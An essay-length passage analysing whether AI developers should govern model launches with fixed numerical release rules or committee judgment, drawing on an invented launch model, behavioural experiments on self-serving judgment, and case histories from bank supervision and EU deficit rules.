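Many personal rules, such as a diet, have no outside enforcer. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, explain how such a rule can still restrain the person who made it. In their model, a person doesn't know exactly how strong his will is and can't accurately recall how strong a past temptation felt, but he tends to remember what he did. If he gives in, he concludes that his will is probably weak, and next time he may not even try to resist. He has a reason to hold out today because giving in would reduce his confidence in his own will.

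A weak-willed person resists temptation if the net burden of resisting, as he feels it in the moment, is no greater than the discounted value of the confidence he would lose by giving in, multiplied by the chance that he will remember the lapse. Keeping a written record therefore helps. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Kirby and Guastello as evidence that people link their present choices to future ones. The subjects had preferred a smaller payment now to a larger one in six days. When they learned that they would face the same choice five times, 33% switched to waiting. The share rose to 46% when the experimenters suggested that the first choice predicted the others, though the sample was too small to establish that this second increase was real.

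A dieter can follow a flexible rule and eat cake at a wedding without losing faith in the diet if he can later tell a real excuse from an invented one. If he can't, Bénabou and Tirole find that the flexible rule fails, because a false excuse protects his self-image as well as a true one does. A bright-line rule that accepts no excuses can preserve his self-control, but it makes him refuse the wedding cake too. People with little confidence may become compulsive, refusing every exception even when this leaves them worse off.

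Precedents may matter at least as much to a company as to a dieter. A company's minutes should be more reliable than a dieter's memory, but a new member of a launch committee learns what the release rule means partly from how earlier committees treated it. The point about excuses also applies to companies. Outsiders can check whether a competitor has released a comparable model. An exception for cases where delay would hurt users more than release is riskier to write into the rule, because outsiders would have much more trouble checking that claim.

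The model is also a reason for caution about outside enforcement. Someone who is forced to behave well learns nothing about his own willpower, and may show less self-control once he is free. Likewise, if a regulator orders a pause, employees get no evidence about whether their company would have paused on its own.

### When the rule loses less

Whether binding oneself is better than keeping discretion depends on how strong the temptation is and how crude the rule is. Economists call a version of this problem delegation, and Bengt Holmström began work on it in the 1970s. A principal lets a better-informed agent decide, but the agent's aims differ slightly from the principal's. The principal can limit the agent's options but can't pay for good choices. *Optimal Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) derives the best limits under broad conditions, assuming that the principal can commit to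 them. The usual lesson is to allow more freedom when the agent's aims are close to the principal's and when the agent knows a lot that the principal doesn't.

The following invented example is in that spirit but adds test errors and gaming. Each candidate model has a level of harm *h* that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, so each one-unit band contains 5% of the models (a density of *f* = 0.05). Launching brings a benefit of *c* = 8, so it is right when *h* is below 8. The loss from a mistaken decision is the difference between *h* and *c*. For example, shipping a model with a harm of 10 loses 2, and holding back one with a harm of 7 loses 1.

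A committee using its judgment sees *h* exactly, but revenue pressure, *b*, leads it to ship every candidate with *h* up to *c* + *b*. It wrongly ships a share *f*·*b* of candidates, with an average loss of *b*/2 on each, so the expected loss per candidate is *f*·*b*²/2. If *b* is 3, the committee wrongly ships 15% of candidates, and the expected loss is 0.225 per candidate.

The rule relies on a test that measures *h* with an error of mean zero and variance *σ*². Gaming lowers every score by *g*. The combined effect is the same as moving the limit by *g* minus the error, so the expected loss is *f*·(*σ*² + *g*²)/2. The rule does better than judgment when *b*² is greater than *σ*² + *g*². With *σ* = 2, the rule's expected loss is 0.125 when *g* = 1 and 0.256 when *g* = 2.5, at which point judgment does better. The two break even when *g* is about 2.24. If *σ* were above 3, judgment would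 do better even without gaming.

The pull is squared because a stronger pull causes both more mistakes and worse ones. Suppose *b* is 0 at half of all launches and 6 at the other half. The average is still 3, but the loss from judgment doubles to 0.45. So a committee that is sensible for most of the year may still do more damage than a crude rule if it gives in heavily to pressure when a competitor ships.

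Predictable gaming is easier to handle. If the company knows that engineers take one unit off every score, it can lower the limit by one, which reduces the rule's loss to 0.1, though engineers may respond by gaming more. Telling the committee to be three units stricter would probably be less effective, because the same people would apply the instruction under the same pressure.

Judgment has one advantage that the averages don't show. This committee never ships a model with a harm above 11, while a noisy test sometimes lets one through. If the test's errors follow a bell curve, a model with a harm of 12 passes about 7% of the time. The calculation counts harm in proportion to its size, so if harms above 11 were catastrophic, judgment could be the better choice even though its calculated loss is larger. Harms of that kind are most likely with the most dangerous flagship models.

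### Waivers, noisy committees and harms the test misses

If half of all cases go back to the committee at random, the expected loss is the average of the rule's and the committee's, 0.175. But real committees grant waivers when they want to launch, not at random. The table compares several arrangements, assuming *b* = 3, *σ* = 2, *g* = 1 and bell-shaped test errors.

| Arrangement | Expected loss per candidate |
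|---|---|
| Judgment alone | 0.225 |
| Rule alone | 0.125 |
| Half of all cases return to the committee at random | 0.175 |
| Committee excuses any failed model it wants to ship | 0.258 |
| Committee excuses only failed models with harm below *c* | 0.104 |
| Committee may stop models that pass, but excuse none that fail | 0.092 |

If the committee can waive any block, combining the rule with waivers is worse than having no rule. The rule no longer stops anything the committee wants to ship, while some models that the committee would have stopped are still released because they pass. Even perfect waivers improve on the rule alone by only 0.021, because gaming already makes wrongful blocks fairly rare. The best arrangement in the table lets the committee add blocks but not remove them.

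Real committees also misjudge harm. If the committee's estimate of harm has an error with variance *τ*², its loss becomes *f*·(*b*² + *τ*²)/2. With *τ* = 2, that loss is 0.325, and the rule does better even at a *g* of 2.5. If the committee knows nothing beyond the test score, it repeats the test's errors, and revenue also biases its decision. The case for judgment therefore depends on evidence that the score leaves out, such as an experienced tester's warning.

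Judgment does better when enough candidates do a kind of harm that the test misses altogether. Suppose some candidates do five units of harm that the test can't detect but the committee can see, and that their total harm is as evenly spread as everyone else's. For these candidates the rule's limit is effectively six units too high instead of one, and the expected loss is 1.0. If one candidate in ten is like this, the rule's overall expected loss is about 0.213, slightly less than judgment's. Judgment does better once the share exceeds roughly one in nine. A developer can't calculate that share for harms it hasn't discovered, which is a good reason to let the committee stop a model that passes the test.

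### Rules that leave some room

Susanne Lohmann studied exceptions that carry a penalty in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does and lets the banker set interest rates. The government can overrule the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does. She found that the penalty should be above zero but not prohibitive. In normal times the banker acts independently. After an extreme shock, the banker gives the government enough of what it wants to avoid being overruled. The result assumes that both sides know the penalty and can see how severe the shock is.

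The same idea works in the invented launch model if the committee has to pay a fee to excuse a failed model. The committee overvalues every launch by 3, so a fee of 3 cancels the bias, and the committee will pay only for models that are worth launching. That gives the 0.104 in the table, not counting the fee, which somebody else receives. A fee of 1 gives 0.161, and a free waiver gives 0.258. In practice nobody knows *b*, and the deterrent may not be money. OpenAI's framework requires a public announcement before the company can lower its safeguards to match a rival's, so publicity is part of the deterrent to using that escape clause. Anthropic's 2023 pause commitment also had an escape clause.

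Another possibility is to allow discretion up to a cap. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) considers a person who is tempted to spend too much now but sometimes has a good reason to spend, which nobody else can verify. Under a condition on how those needs are distributed, the best arrangement is to require a minimum amount of saving, which caps spending but leaves the person free to choose below the cap. The cap also restricts people with unusually urgent needs, because nobody else can tell them apart from people who are merely tempted. The result depends on perfect enforcement of the cap.

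For a launch, this could mean setting a ceiling on the test score. The committee would use its judgment for models below the ceiling, and nobody could release a model above it. In the invented model, a ceiling two units higher than the ideal limit still reduces the loss under judgment from 0.225 to 0.155, so a company that can't agree on the exact limit could gain from a rough one. Developers could also cap the number of users in a first release, which is closer to the spending decision in the original model.

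Marina Halac and Pierre Yared dropped the assumption of perfect enforcement in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (2022). In their model, a government is tempted to overspend, and only it knows how urgent its needs are. It can break any limit by accepting a penalty, but the size of that penalty is capped. Under a certain condition on the distribution of needs, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest available penalty for any breach, however small. If penalties are weak and extreme needs are rare, the best limit is one the government breaks in those extreme cases. Otherwise, it is one the government always keeps.

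An occasional breach doesn't prove that a release rule was badly designed, if the case was extreme and the company suffered the penalty. But strict wording can't make up for a weak penalty. If the worst consequence of breaking a 5% limit is a week of bad press and the launch is worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the company will probably ship at 6.2%. It would have more reason to delay the launch if its largest customers could cancel their contracts over the breach.

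## Experiments on precision, self-serving judgment and commitment

The invented launch model assumed how strongly revenue sways the committee and how much engineers game the test. Experimenters have looked for similar effects in real people. They give volunteers or professionals a reason to prefer one answer, vary how much room the facts or the rule leave for interpretation, and count how many people reach the answer that suits them. The general tendency is called motivated reasoning. People who want a particular conclusion examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, often without noticing.

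In an experiment that Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992, students used a strip of paper to test their saliva for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. The strip never changed color. Students who believed this meant they had the deficiency took longer to accept the result, and were more likely to repeat the test, than students who believed it meant they didn't. A launch team that reruns its test after a failing score of 6.2%, but never after a passing score of 4.8%, does much the same.

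### Choosing not to know

The best-known experiment on avoiding unwelcome facts is in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). It uses two versions of a game in which one participant, the decider, chooses between A and B. The choice sets the payments of both the decider and an anonymous stranger.

| Choice | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | Decider $6, stranger $1 | Decider $6, stranger $5 |
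| B | Decider $5, stranger $5 | Decider $5, stranger $1 |

When deciders knew that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more. Other deciders knew only that each version was equally likely. They could click a button to find out, for free, which one they were playing, but 44% didn't. In this second group, 37% of the deciders whose interests conflicted with the stranger's chose B.

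Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, adds that 86% of the people who stayed ignorant took the extra dollar. Of those who clicked and found a conflict, 75% chose B, about the same as in the group that had known all along. Nearly all the drop in generosity therefore came from people who hadn't looked.

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009), a comment with the same main title as the original paper, checked whether people had merely been avoiding an extra click. In the new experiment, 54 students at Emory University played on paper, and deciders had to open a folder marked either "reveal" or "do not reveal", so staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. The share choosing B was 78% when the payments were known and 22% when deciders could avoid knowing them. Only half of the students were deciders,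 so each percentage comes from a handful of people, but the pattern matches the original.

*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, suggests a smaller effect. It found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when they were given it, less than half the drop in the original experiment.

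Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, found that 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) stayed ignorant across 14 published studies, but the rate varied from 16% to 73% between studies. Some experiments in Norway and some involving donations found no effect, and part of the ignorance is probably inattention. These findings don't justify expecting 40% of a launch committee to skip the safety results.

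The conditions that change the rate of ignorance are more useful to a company than the average rate. Grossman and Hua report that time pressure makes ignorance more common, which is a concern for decisions made close to a launch date. Ignorance is less common when information is easy to get, and it fell sharply in one experiment that showed people the payments unless they opted out. A company can copy that arrangement by putting the failed tests on the first page of the launch file. Ignorance can also protect a decision-maker from blame, which may give an executive another reason not to ask.

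Businesses seem to use this shield. Konow gives the example of once-prudent lenders who chose not to document applicants' incomes before the financial crisis of 2007–08.

A 5% rule can't be applied without a score, so it forces somebody to run the test and read the result. A committee with full discretion may never order the test, and can then truthfully say that it knew of no problem. But a company could also make the test compulsory and leave the launch decision to judgment, so these experiments support requiring a test result more clearly than they support a fixed limit.

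These experiments also bear on how a company words its rule. Spiekermann describes an explanation he proposed with a colleague, Weiss: some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. On this account, their norm doesn't cover uncertainty, so they aren't evading it. The rule "Do not launch a model known to be dangerous" has the same gap, since a company can comply by not finding out whether the model is dangerous. "Do not launch a model until it has passed this test" closes the gap by requiring the company to test the model first.

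### Stretching uncertain evidence

People who do look at the evidence may still report it in their own favor. In *Stretching the Truth*, Schweitzer and Hsee (2002) ran four experiments on people who had uncertain private information and a motive to shade it. The participants did shade it, but they didn't simply report whatever benefited them most. According to the paper, the values people report depend on how "elastic" their information is, meaning how vague or uncertain it is.

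Suppose one tester privately believes that an update gives bad medical advice between 3% and 9% of the time, while another has narrowed the range to between 6% and 6.4%. Under pressure, neither would tell the committee 1%, but the first might say 4% and feel honest, and the second would probably say 6%.

This is a good argument for numbers, but the measurement has to be precise as well as the rule. A score of 6.2% from 1,000 conversations was consistent with a true rate of 4.7%, so a team that wants to launch can call the update borderline. With 10,000 conversations, the range would be roughly 5.7% to 6.7%, and nobody could plausibly claim that the true rate was below 5%. More testing makes it harder to interpret results wishfully, whether the company uses a rule or case-by-case judgment.

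Complexity may have the opposite effect. Grossman and Hua highlight work by Exley and Kessler (2024) that documents self-serving mistakes in a broad range of confusing decisions. A launch file with several hundred evaluation scores is confusing, and any errors its readers make may favor their own interests rather than cancel out.

A person can also bend a standard in their own favor without distorting the facts. Spiekermann recounts an experiment by Konow in which paired participants each stuffed ten envelopes. The experimenter credited one member of each pair with 55 to 75 cents per envelope and the other with 25 to 45 cents, and told both that the difference was arbitrary. The better-paid participant then divided the joint earnings and kept 59% on average.

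Konow next asked the same people, who now had nothing to gain, to divide money between two strangers who had been in those positions. Excluding people whose choices didn't fit the theory, 39% gave more to the stranger with the higher rate. Participants in a control group, who had never divided money for themselves, split it equally. After favoring themselves, some people had apparently come to believe that the person with the higher rate deserved more. Spiekermann concedes that they may instead have sympathized with the stranger who had been in their position.

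If Konow's reading is right, a committee that excused a 5.5% score in March may judge a 6.5% score in June sincerely and still be biased by its earlier decision. Warning its members about commercial pressure would then do little good. A reviewer who took no part in the March decision might help more because, like the control group in the experiment, they would have no earlier choice to defend.

People also misjudge what others will accept. In an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez, again described by Spiekermann, one player proposed how to divide $10, and the other could accept or leave both with nothing. The proposer could offer an equal split, offer $8 for himself and $2 for the other, or let a coin toss decide between those two splits. The coin toss favors the proposer, who gets $6.50 on average if the other player accepts. Among proposers, 81% thought it fair. They guessed that 76% of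 receivers would agree, but only 51% did. A product team may be just as wrong about which risks its users would tolerate, but it can ask them.

### A rule with a gray area

None of these experiments compares a clear rule with an unclear one. Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, came closer with an online experiment in which 1,620 Americans moved a circle past a traffic light to a finish line. Each started with 20 points, worth £1 in total, and lost a point every second. Participants read that "the rule is to wait until the traffic light turns green", which took 12 seconds. Nobody punished violations.

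When the light went directly from red to green, 58% of participants waited for green. For another group, the light turned yellow after 9 seconds and green after 12. The rule was still to wait for green, but only 39% did. The share who ran the red light didn't change, so the whole difference came from people who moved on yellow and saved about 15 pence.

Other participants first saw a recording of an earlier player. Compliance with the clear rule fell from 58% to 47% when that player ran the red light at once, and to 39% when the player waited 9 seconds before running it. Seeing a player obey the rule raised compliance only slightly, to 64%. Combining the yellow light with a player who moved after 9 seconds had about the same effect as either alone, which suggests that many people comply until they have one usable excuse, and that a second adds little.

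In a separate study of 1,606 people, Molleman and colleagues asked how acceptable each move was. Participants disapproved less of moving early when the light was yellow. After seeing someone break the rule, they expected more people to break it. Similarly, if a company's policy covered "major releases" and one team shipped a large update as a minor one, reclassification might become less embarrassing and more expected.

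This is some of the best evidence that precise drafting matters, but the task was artificial. Waiting at the light protected nobody, so participants may have seen little reason to obey beyond the instruction itself. American drivers also aren't used to a yellow light between red and green. Both groups had a rule, so the experiment tested the effect of a gap in a rule. The result may not apply to a committee that is told to weigh everything, because its members aren't looking for a gap.

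Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, compared rules with standards directly. When participants had no information about what other people did, rules and standards had similar effects on compliance. Their effects differed when the experimenters introduced social norms, and a second study found a similar relationship with self-interest. Norms of noncompliance had a much greater effect than norms of compliance, which fits the traffic light result.

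A company that compares its release methods in a quarter with little competitive pressure may therefore find no difference between them. A comparison matters more after a rival has released an unsafe model and apparently faced no consequences.

### When professionals get a precise standard

Experiments with accountants and tax advisers complicate the simple case for rules, which is that precision leaves less room for self-serving judgment. These professionals apply technical standards for a living, often for a client or employer who wants a particular answer.

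Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson (1995) ran two experiments with tax practitioners on a standard for how much support a doubtful position needs before a practitioner may take it without disclosing it. One version stated this threshold in vague words, and another set a stricter numerical threshold. Practitioners given the vague version interpreted its wording generously to justify aggressive positions. Those given the number couldn't do that, so they interpreted the evidence generously instead and reported as aggressively as the others, despite the stricter standard.

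Suppose a tax practitioner thinks a deduction has about a 30% chance of surviving a court challenge. Under a standard of "reasonable support", she can decide 30% is reasonable. If the standard changes to 40%, she can reread the precedents and decide the chance is 42%. Her discretion has moved from interpreting the standard to assessing the facts, as the legal skeptics predicted.

The finding is a serious problem for any release rule that attaches a number to an expert's estimate. Under a rule such as "Do not launch if the probability of serious misuse exceeds 1%", whoever estimates the probability effectively decides the launch, however strict the threshold looks. The problem is smaller for the 5% rule, which uses a count of failed conversations. Staff can't change that count just by feeling more optimistic, though they can still relabel borderline answers.

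Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, found in two experiments that chief financial officers reported less aggressively under a less precise standard than under a more precise one. The officers also agreed with one another more under the less precise standard, although consistency is supposed to be one of the main benefits of rules.

Part of the explanation may be that a precise limit also lets people see what they can get away with. Under the American lease rules of the time, a lease that ran for at least 75% of an asset's useful life went on the balance sheet as a debt. A company that wanted to keep the debt off its books could negotiate a lease for 74%. Auditors surveyed about their real clients have described this kind of structuring. Under a standard that covers leases running for "most" of an asset's life, 74% is no longer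 safe, and an officer who reports aggressively has to worry that an auditor or a court will disagree.

This second worry may not exist inside an AI company. Financial officers answer to auditors, regulators and shareholders who can sue. If a launch committee sets its own standard and nobody outside reviews how it applied that standard, its members have nothing to fear from vagueness. The result therefore supports vague standards with strong outside review more than it supports vague standards in general. It becomes more relevant to AI developers as lawsuits and outside assessors multiply.

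Agoglia and colleagues also varied the strength of the audit committee, the part of a company's board that oversees its financial reporting. A strong committee made officers less likely to report aggressively under the precise standard but had no effect under the less precise one. Overseers may need a definite rule to enforce, or officers may already have been careful under the less precise standard, leaving little to correct. The first explanation suggests that a company with a fixed release rule should invest in independent oversight, and both suggest that a precise rule with weak oversight is a bad combination.

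A release rule can avoid some of the trouble with leases if meeting its limit is required for launch but doesn't guarantee it. The 74% lease works because meeting the limit settles the matter in the company's favor. If a score below 5% only makes a launch possible, engineers gain less by steering the score to 4.9%, because the committee can still ask whether the advice has improved. This arrangement also did best in the invented model, but for a different reason, because that model treated the amount of gaming as fixed.

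### When luck looks like competence

Launch committees make a series of decisions and learn from earlier ones. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied what people learn from near misses, cases in which only luck prevented a failure. They asked participants to rate the manager of a space mission. Some read that the mission had succeeded, others that it had escaped disaster by chance, and others that it had failed. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions.

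Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed. NASA employees and contractors did this, and so did students. In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't, because the danger felt smaller to them, though their estimates of the probability of failure didn't necessarily fall.

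Surviving a risk is some evidence that the risk is low, but it can justify only a small increase in confidence. Suppose a committee thinks it equally likely that waiving the rule causes serious harm once in 10 launches or once in 100. After one harmless waiver, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 48%. After five in a row, it is still about 38%. A committee that feels reassured after one or two harmless waivers is therefore far more confident than the evidence justifies.

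Near-miss bias is a strong argument against letting a committee reset its limit at each launch, because most bad decisions about rare harms will turn out fine. A fixed limit stays the same after a lucky escape. But the people who can amend it are prone to the same bias, and they would cite a run of harmless exceptions when proposing a looser limit. Engineers and managers on the Space Shuttle program had such a run before the *Challenger* launch.

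A company could correct for this by reviewing near misses as if they had been failures. If an update scored 6.2%, went out under a waiver and led to no complaints or known harm, the reviewer would still ask what users were told and how many of them were taking the medicine.

### Locked accounts and forfeited deposits

Experiments on commitment test whether people will accept a restraint and whether it changes what they do. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), working with a bank in the Philippines, surveyed 1,777 current or former clients and offered a randomly chosen 710 of them a savings account that they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had picked. The bank allowed early withdrawals for events such as a medical emergency, but asked for documents. The account paid no extra interest in return for the restriction.

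Of the 710 clients, 202 (28.4%) opened a locked account. After twelve months, average savings in the group assigned to receive the offer had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group. That comparison includes people who declined, so it doesn't simply reflect keen savers being more likely to want a locked account.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers, also in the Philippines, a harsher contract. Smokers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed it. Smokers who were offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months.

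The average effect of 3 points covers everyone who was offered the contract, and most of them declined. If the offer affected only the 11% who signed, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points (3 divided by 0.11). The contract seems to have worked well for people who wanted it, but most refused, and they may have included many who needed it most.

Both experiments support the claim that precommitment can change behavior, but their participants could not simply drop the commitment. The bank held the savings, and a laboratory result decided who lost a deposit. If an AI company's leaders can drop its release policy, the policy is closer to a smoker's resolution to quit with no deposit at stake.

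The other qualification is that few smokers signed the contract. If developers behaved the same way, one in nine would sign a strict release contract and the rest would go on launching as before. Take-up could be even lower without a law or an agreement among developers, because a developer that delays a launch may lose ground to rivals, while a smoker gains from quitting whether or not the neighbors quit.

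### From the laboratory to the launch meeting

Self-serving judgment could be weaker or stronger in a launch committee than in these participants, most of whom decided alone, once, for small sums. Committee members have colleagues, minutes and legal advice, and they may lose their jobs over either a bad release or a missed date. The sums are also far larger than the 15 pence that tempted people to move on yellow.

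Groups don't reliably correct the bias. Spiekermann argues that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it. Dana, Weber and Kuang ran a version of their game with two deciders, in which the stranger got the low payment only if both chose it. As Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) recounts, each decider was much more likely to choose selfishly than a person deciding alone, since neither could be singled out for blame.

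A committee in which every member can veto a launch has the same structure, because a bad model ships only if everyone approves it. A second veto still helps if it doesn't make members much more likely to choose selfishly. When 26% of single deciders choose selfishly, two independent deciders produce fewer selfish outcomes than one if each chooses selfishly less than about 51% of the time (0.51 × 0.51 is about 0.26), and more if the rate is higher. A company can reduce this risk by recording each member's vote with reasons, so that a member who approves a bad launch can't shift responsibility to the others.

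Publicity may restrain people too, but the measured effect is modest. Spiekermann describes a game in which 701 members of the German public could divide either €1,000 or €3,000 with a stranger. When the recipient would never learn which sum it was, 7.6% of the people with €3,000 gave exactly €500, which looks like an equal split of €1,000, compared with 2.6% when the recipient would find out. Publishing a model's scores might deter a similar pretense, though most people in this game didn't attempt it even when they could.

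Laboratory participants, unlike executives, can't rewrite the rule or appoint the person who applies it. The experiments therefore show how people interpret evidence generously and evade rules in small ways, but reveal almost nothing about how people redefine rules.

A closer test would give real safety staff the same invented launch file, with a fixed rule for half of them and full discretion for the rest. Researchers would tell some in each half that a competitor had just shipped. If the rule made as large a difference as the yellow light did, 58% against 39%, they would need about 105 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible with individual employees, but testing whole committees would take more than 200 of them, and only a few companies train the most advanced models.

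## Statistics from banking, public budgets, accounting and drug approval

Bank supervisors, finance ministers, auditors and drug reviewers have made far more decisions than AI launch committees, often when someone with money or votes at stake wanted a particular answer. Researchers can count the outcomes. But nobody assigned rules and judgment to these cases at random, so the figures reflect recessions, politics and the kinds of cases that arose, as well as the method used.

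### Supervisors who waited

In the early 1980s, many American savings institutions were insolvent. They had lent money at fixed rates for up to thirty years and then had to pay depositors much more when interest rates rose. Supervisors had wide discretion over when to close an institution, and they had reasons to wait, because the deposit insurance fund couldn't afford to close them all, interest rates might fall, and some owners had allies in Congress. In 1987 five senators met with regulators about Lincoln Savings, whose owner had raised money for them. The government didn't seize Lincoln until 1989, and the institution's failure cost about $3 billion.

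Delay was expensive because the owners of an insolvent institution have little left to lose. If a risky loan pays off, they keep the gain, and if it fails, the insurer pays the depositors. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut estimated in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (2000) that the cleanup cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Earlier closures would have avoided some of that cost, but not the losses that rising interest rates had already caused.

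*Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found a similar reluctance among supervisors of commercial banks, who preferred to work informally with a bank's managers. In about half of 72 sampled cases of banks with too little capital, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. GAO concluded that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases. It called for a "tripwire" system that would force regulators to act when a bank engaged in specified unsafe practices.

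Later that year Congress adopted a tripwire called prompt corrective action, but tied its compulsory steps mainly to capital, which is roughly what a bank's assets are worth beyond its debts. A bank whose total capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets must submit a plan to rebuild it. If a narrower measure of capital falls to 2% of total assets, regulators generally have to close the bank within 90 days. They can postpone the closure only if the bank's main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) both agree and document their reasons. Regulators can also treat a bank more strictly than its capital level requires if they find it unsafe. Apart from the joint power to postpone, the design resembles the best arrangement in the invented launch model, where the committee could add blocks but not remove them.

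### A trigger that tripped late

Few banks failed in the years after the law passed, so the 2008 financial crisis was its first hard test. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) followed the 569 banks that fell below the capital limits between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Position in September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Open, but still short of capital or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
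| Merged or dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open, with enough capital and off the problem list | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, although the law's main purpose was to prevent such losses. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first falling below the limits, and their median loss was 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that going through the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

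This is a poor result, but the comparison is not a clean test of the rule. It leaves out banks that raised money to stay above the limits and so never entered the process. The triggers may have helped these banks most, and FDIC officials said banks often hold extra capital for that reason. The comparison also relies on only 25 failures outside the process, mostly of larger banks. A better comparison would be with the same banks in the same crisis without the triggers, but nobody can observe that.

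The main defect was using capital as the trigger. A bank's capital falls only when it records a loss, which may be long after borrowers have stopped paying. Nearly half of the failed banks had spent two or fewer quarters below the first limit. Bad loans gave much earlier warning. In 2006, three or four years before most of the failures, they began rising faster at banks that later failed than at healthy banks. A release rule would have a similar weakness if it blocked further launches only after doctors had confirmed injuries from a model's medical advice, instead of requiring tests of that advice beforehand.

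The rule was triggered late because capital falls late. Supervisors had many of these early warnings and were free to act on them, but often did not. Of 252 banks that failed from 2008 to September 2010, 82.5% had appeared on a regulator's watch list within the previous two years, typically 631 days before failure. Yet GAO found that, of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. For 28%, the first action came in the last 90 days. Among later failures, these shares fell to 22% and 8%.

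Supervisors had some reason to hesitate. GAO built a statistical model that combined several warning signs. For early 2008, it estimated an average risk of failure within a year of about 20% for banks that later failed without tripping the capital limits, and about 3% for healthy banks. If those estimates were right, about four in five banks with a 20% risk would survive the year, so acting against all of them would have imposed expensive restrictions on many banks that didn't need them. Examiners' ratings separated the groups less clearly. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5, banks that failed without tripping the limits averaged 2.13, compared with about 1.75 for healthy banks.

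The record shows little sign that regulators evaded the rule. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's inspector general, concluded that regulators had implemented the triggers appropriately and pointed to the sudden downturn and the limits of relying on capital. Regulators also told GAO that the law had helped state supervisors close banks despite heavy pressure to wait. This testimony is useful, though it comes from the people who run the system. The rule probably constrained regulators less when the bank was very large. Some officials and an industry group said that large banks short of capital were more likely to get financial help or extra time, and the government rescued Citigroup under separate emergency powers.

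People who thought the triggers had failed disagreed about what should replace them. American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels* described bankers using GAO's findings to argue that regulators cared too much about capital. But GAO had recommended that regulators consider adding triggers that would require them to act sooner. Of the 29 experts it surveyed, 12 put an additional trigger among their top three changes, and six chose looser requirements.

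### A better trigger for the last crisis

Later researchers looked for a measure that would trigger action earlier. Kupiec's *Fixing prompt corrective action* (2016) recommended the nonperforming asset coverage ratio as an early-warning statistic. Roughly, it subtracts bad loans from a bank's capital and loss reserves and compares the result with the bank's assets. Cole and White applied the ratio to 433 failed banks in *When Time Is Not on Our Side* (2017). They estimated that late closure accounted for as much as $18.5 billion, or 37%, of the $49.8 billion that these failures cost the FDIC.

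The estimate suggests that a better rule could have saved a lot of money, but the researchers chose the ratio after a crisis in which bad loans had destroyed hundreds of banks. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 for a different reason. Its regulatory capital looked ample, and more than half of its assets were bonds whose issuers were very likely to pay, but the bonds had lost value because interest rates had risen, and depositors fled once they understood this. A trigger based on bad loans would have missed the problem. In GAO's model, large holdings of securities had even counted as a sign of safety. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had noticed weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough, much as in 2008.

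This problem is worse for AI developers, because new models can do harm in ways that older ones could not. Letting a committee stop a model that passes its tests helps only if the committee acts on unfamiliar warnings, and the banking record gives little reason to assume that authority alone will make it do so.

### Governments that judged one another

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 capped the annual budget deficits of European Union members at 3% of GDP. The number had little economic basis. French officials came up with it in 1981, when President Mitterrand wanted a simple rule. France's deficit was then about 2.6%, so a limit of 2% would have been politically painful. The case for having some limit is stronger, because countries that share a currency also share part of the cost of one another's borrowing. But governments have to win elections, and the pressure on them to spend is greatest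 in a recession, when tax revenue is also falling.

The European Commission monitors member states' deficits, but their finance ministers decide what to do when a country breaches the limit. In November 2003 the Commission wanted to move France and Germany closer to fines after repeated breaches. The ministers refused and suspended the proceedings. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case, though not on their own. The European Court of Justice annulled the suspension in 2004, but accepted that the ministers did not have to adopt the Commission's recommendations. In 2005 the governments amended the rules to allow more excuses and longer deadlines.

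The ministers in effect granted a waiver and followed it with a redefinition. Germany had been the leading advocate of strict enforcement when governments negotiated the rules, but that commitment was evidently not enough. Enforcement was weak because the governments responsible for imposing the penalty might soon need leniency themselves. In 2020, by contrast, the EU let governments exceed the limit during the pandemic under an escape clause already in the rules. Governments again ran large deficits, but they did not have to abandon the procedure to do so.

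### Debt that missed the deficit

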